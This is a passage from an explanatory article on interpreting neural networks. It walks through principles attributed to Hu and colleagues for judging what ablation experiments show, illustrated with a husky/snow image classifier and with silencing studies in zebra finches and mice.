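- *Principle 2: information in a network may go unused.* A unit that tracks snow might have no effect on the label.
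- *Principle 3: having an effect differs from having a particular role.* Lowering unit 47 changes some answers, but that alone doesn't show that its job is to signal snow.
- *Principle 4: knowing the parts' roles differs from knowing how they work together.* The 12 units might be substitutes for one another, or some might depend on others.
- *Principle 5: look for what stays the same.* If the auditor trains the model again, unit 47 may no longer respond to snow, but another group of units might do the same job.

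The order isn't fixed, and a late result can send researchers back to reconsider what they should be studying.

Hu and colleagues take several examples from neuroscience. When researchers briefly silence one brain region in zebra finches, the birds' singing deteriorates immediately, but after permanent damage to the same region, their singing recovers. The sudden silencing had disrupted other circuits, so its effect didn't show what the region normally does. Similarly, when researchers remove part of a language model, later parts can partly compensate. The model's weights don't change, but the later parts receive different inputs and so produce different outputs. The amount of compensation varies from one input to the next.

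An experiment on mice shows how to test whether parts can substitute for each other or depend on each other. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons in a region at the front of its brain become active on both sides. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the normal pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity didn't recover before the movement was due. Either side could therefore preserve the plan and restore it in the other. Researchers could test the husky classifier in a similar way by changing the 12 units in different combinations and recording how the rest of the group responds.

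The principles help identify which claim an experiment supports, but Hu and colleagues don't say how large an effect must be, or how many other routes researchers must rule out, before they can say that a model uses a feature. An auditor who followed every principle would still have to decide whether a unit responsible for six answers in 100 belongs in the explanation.
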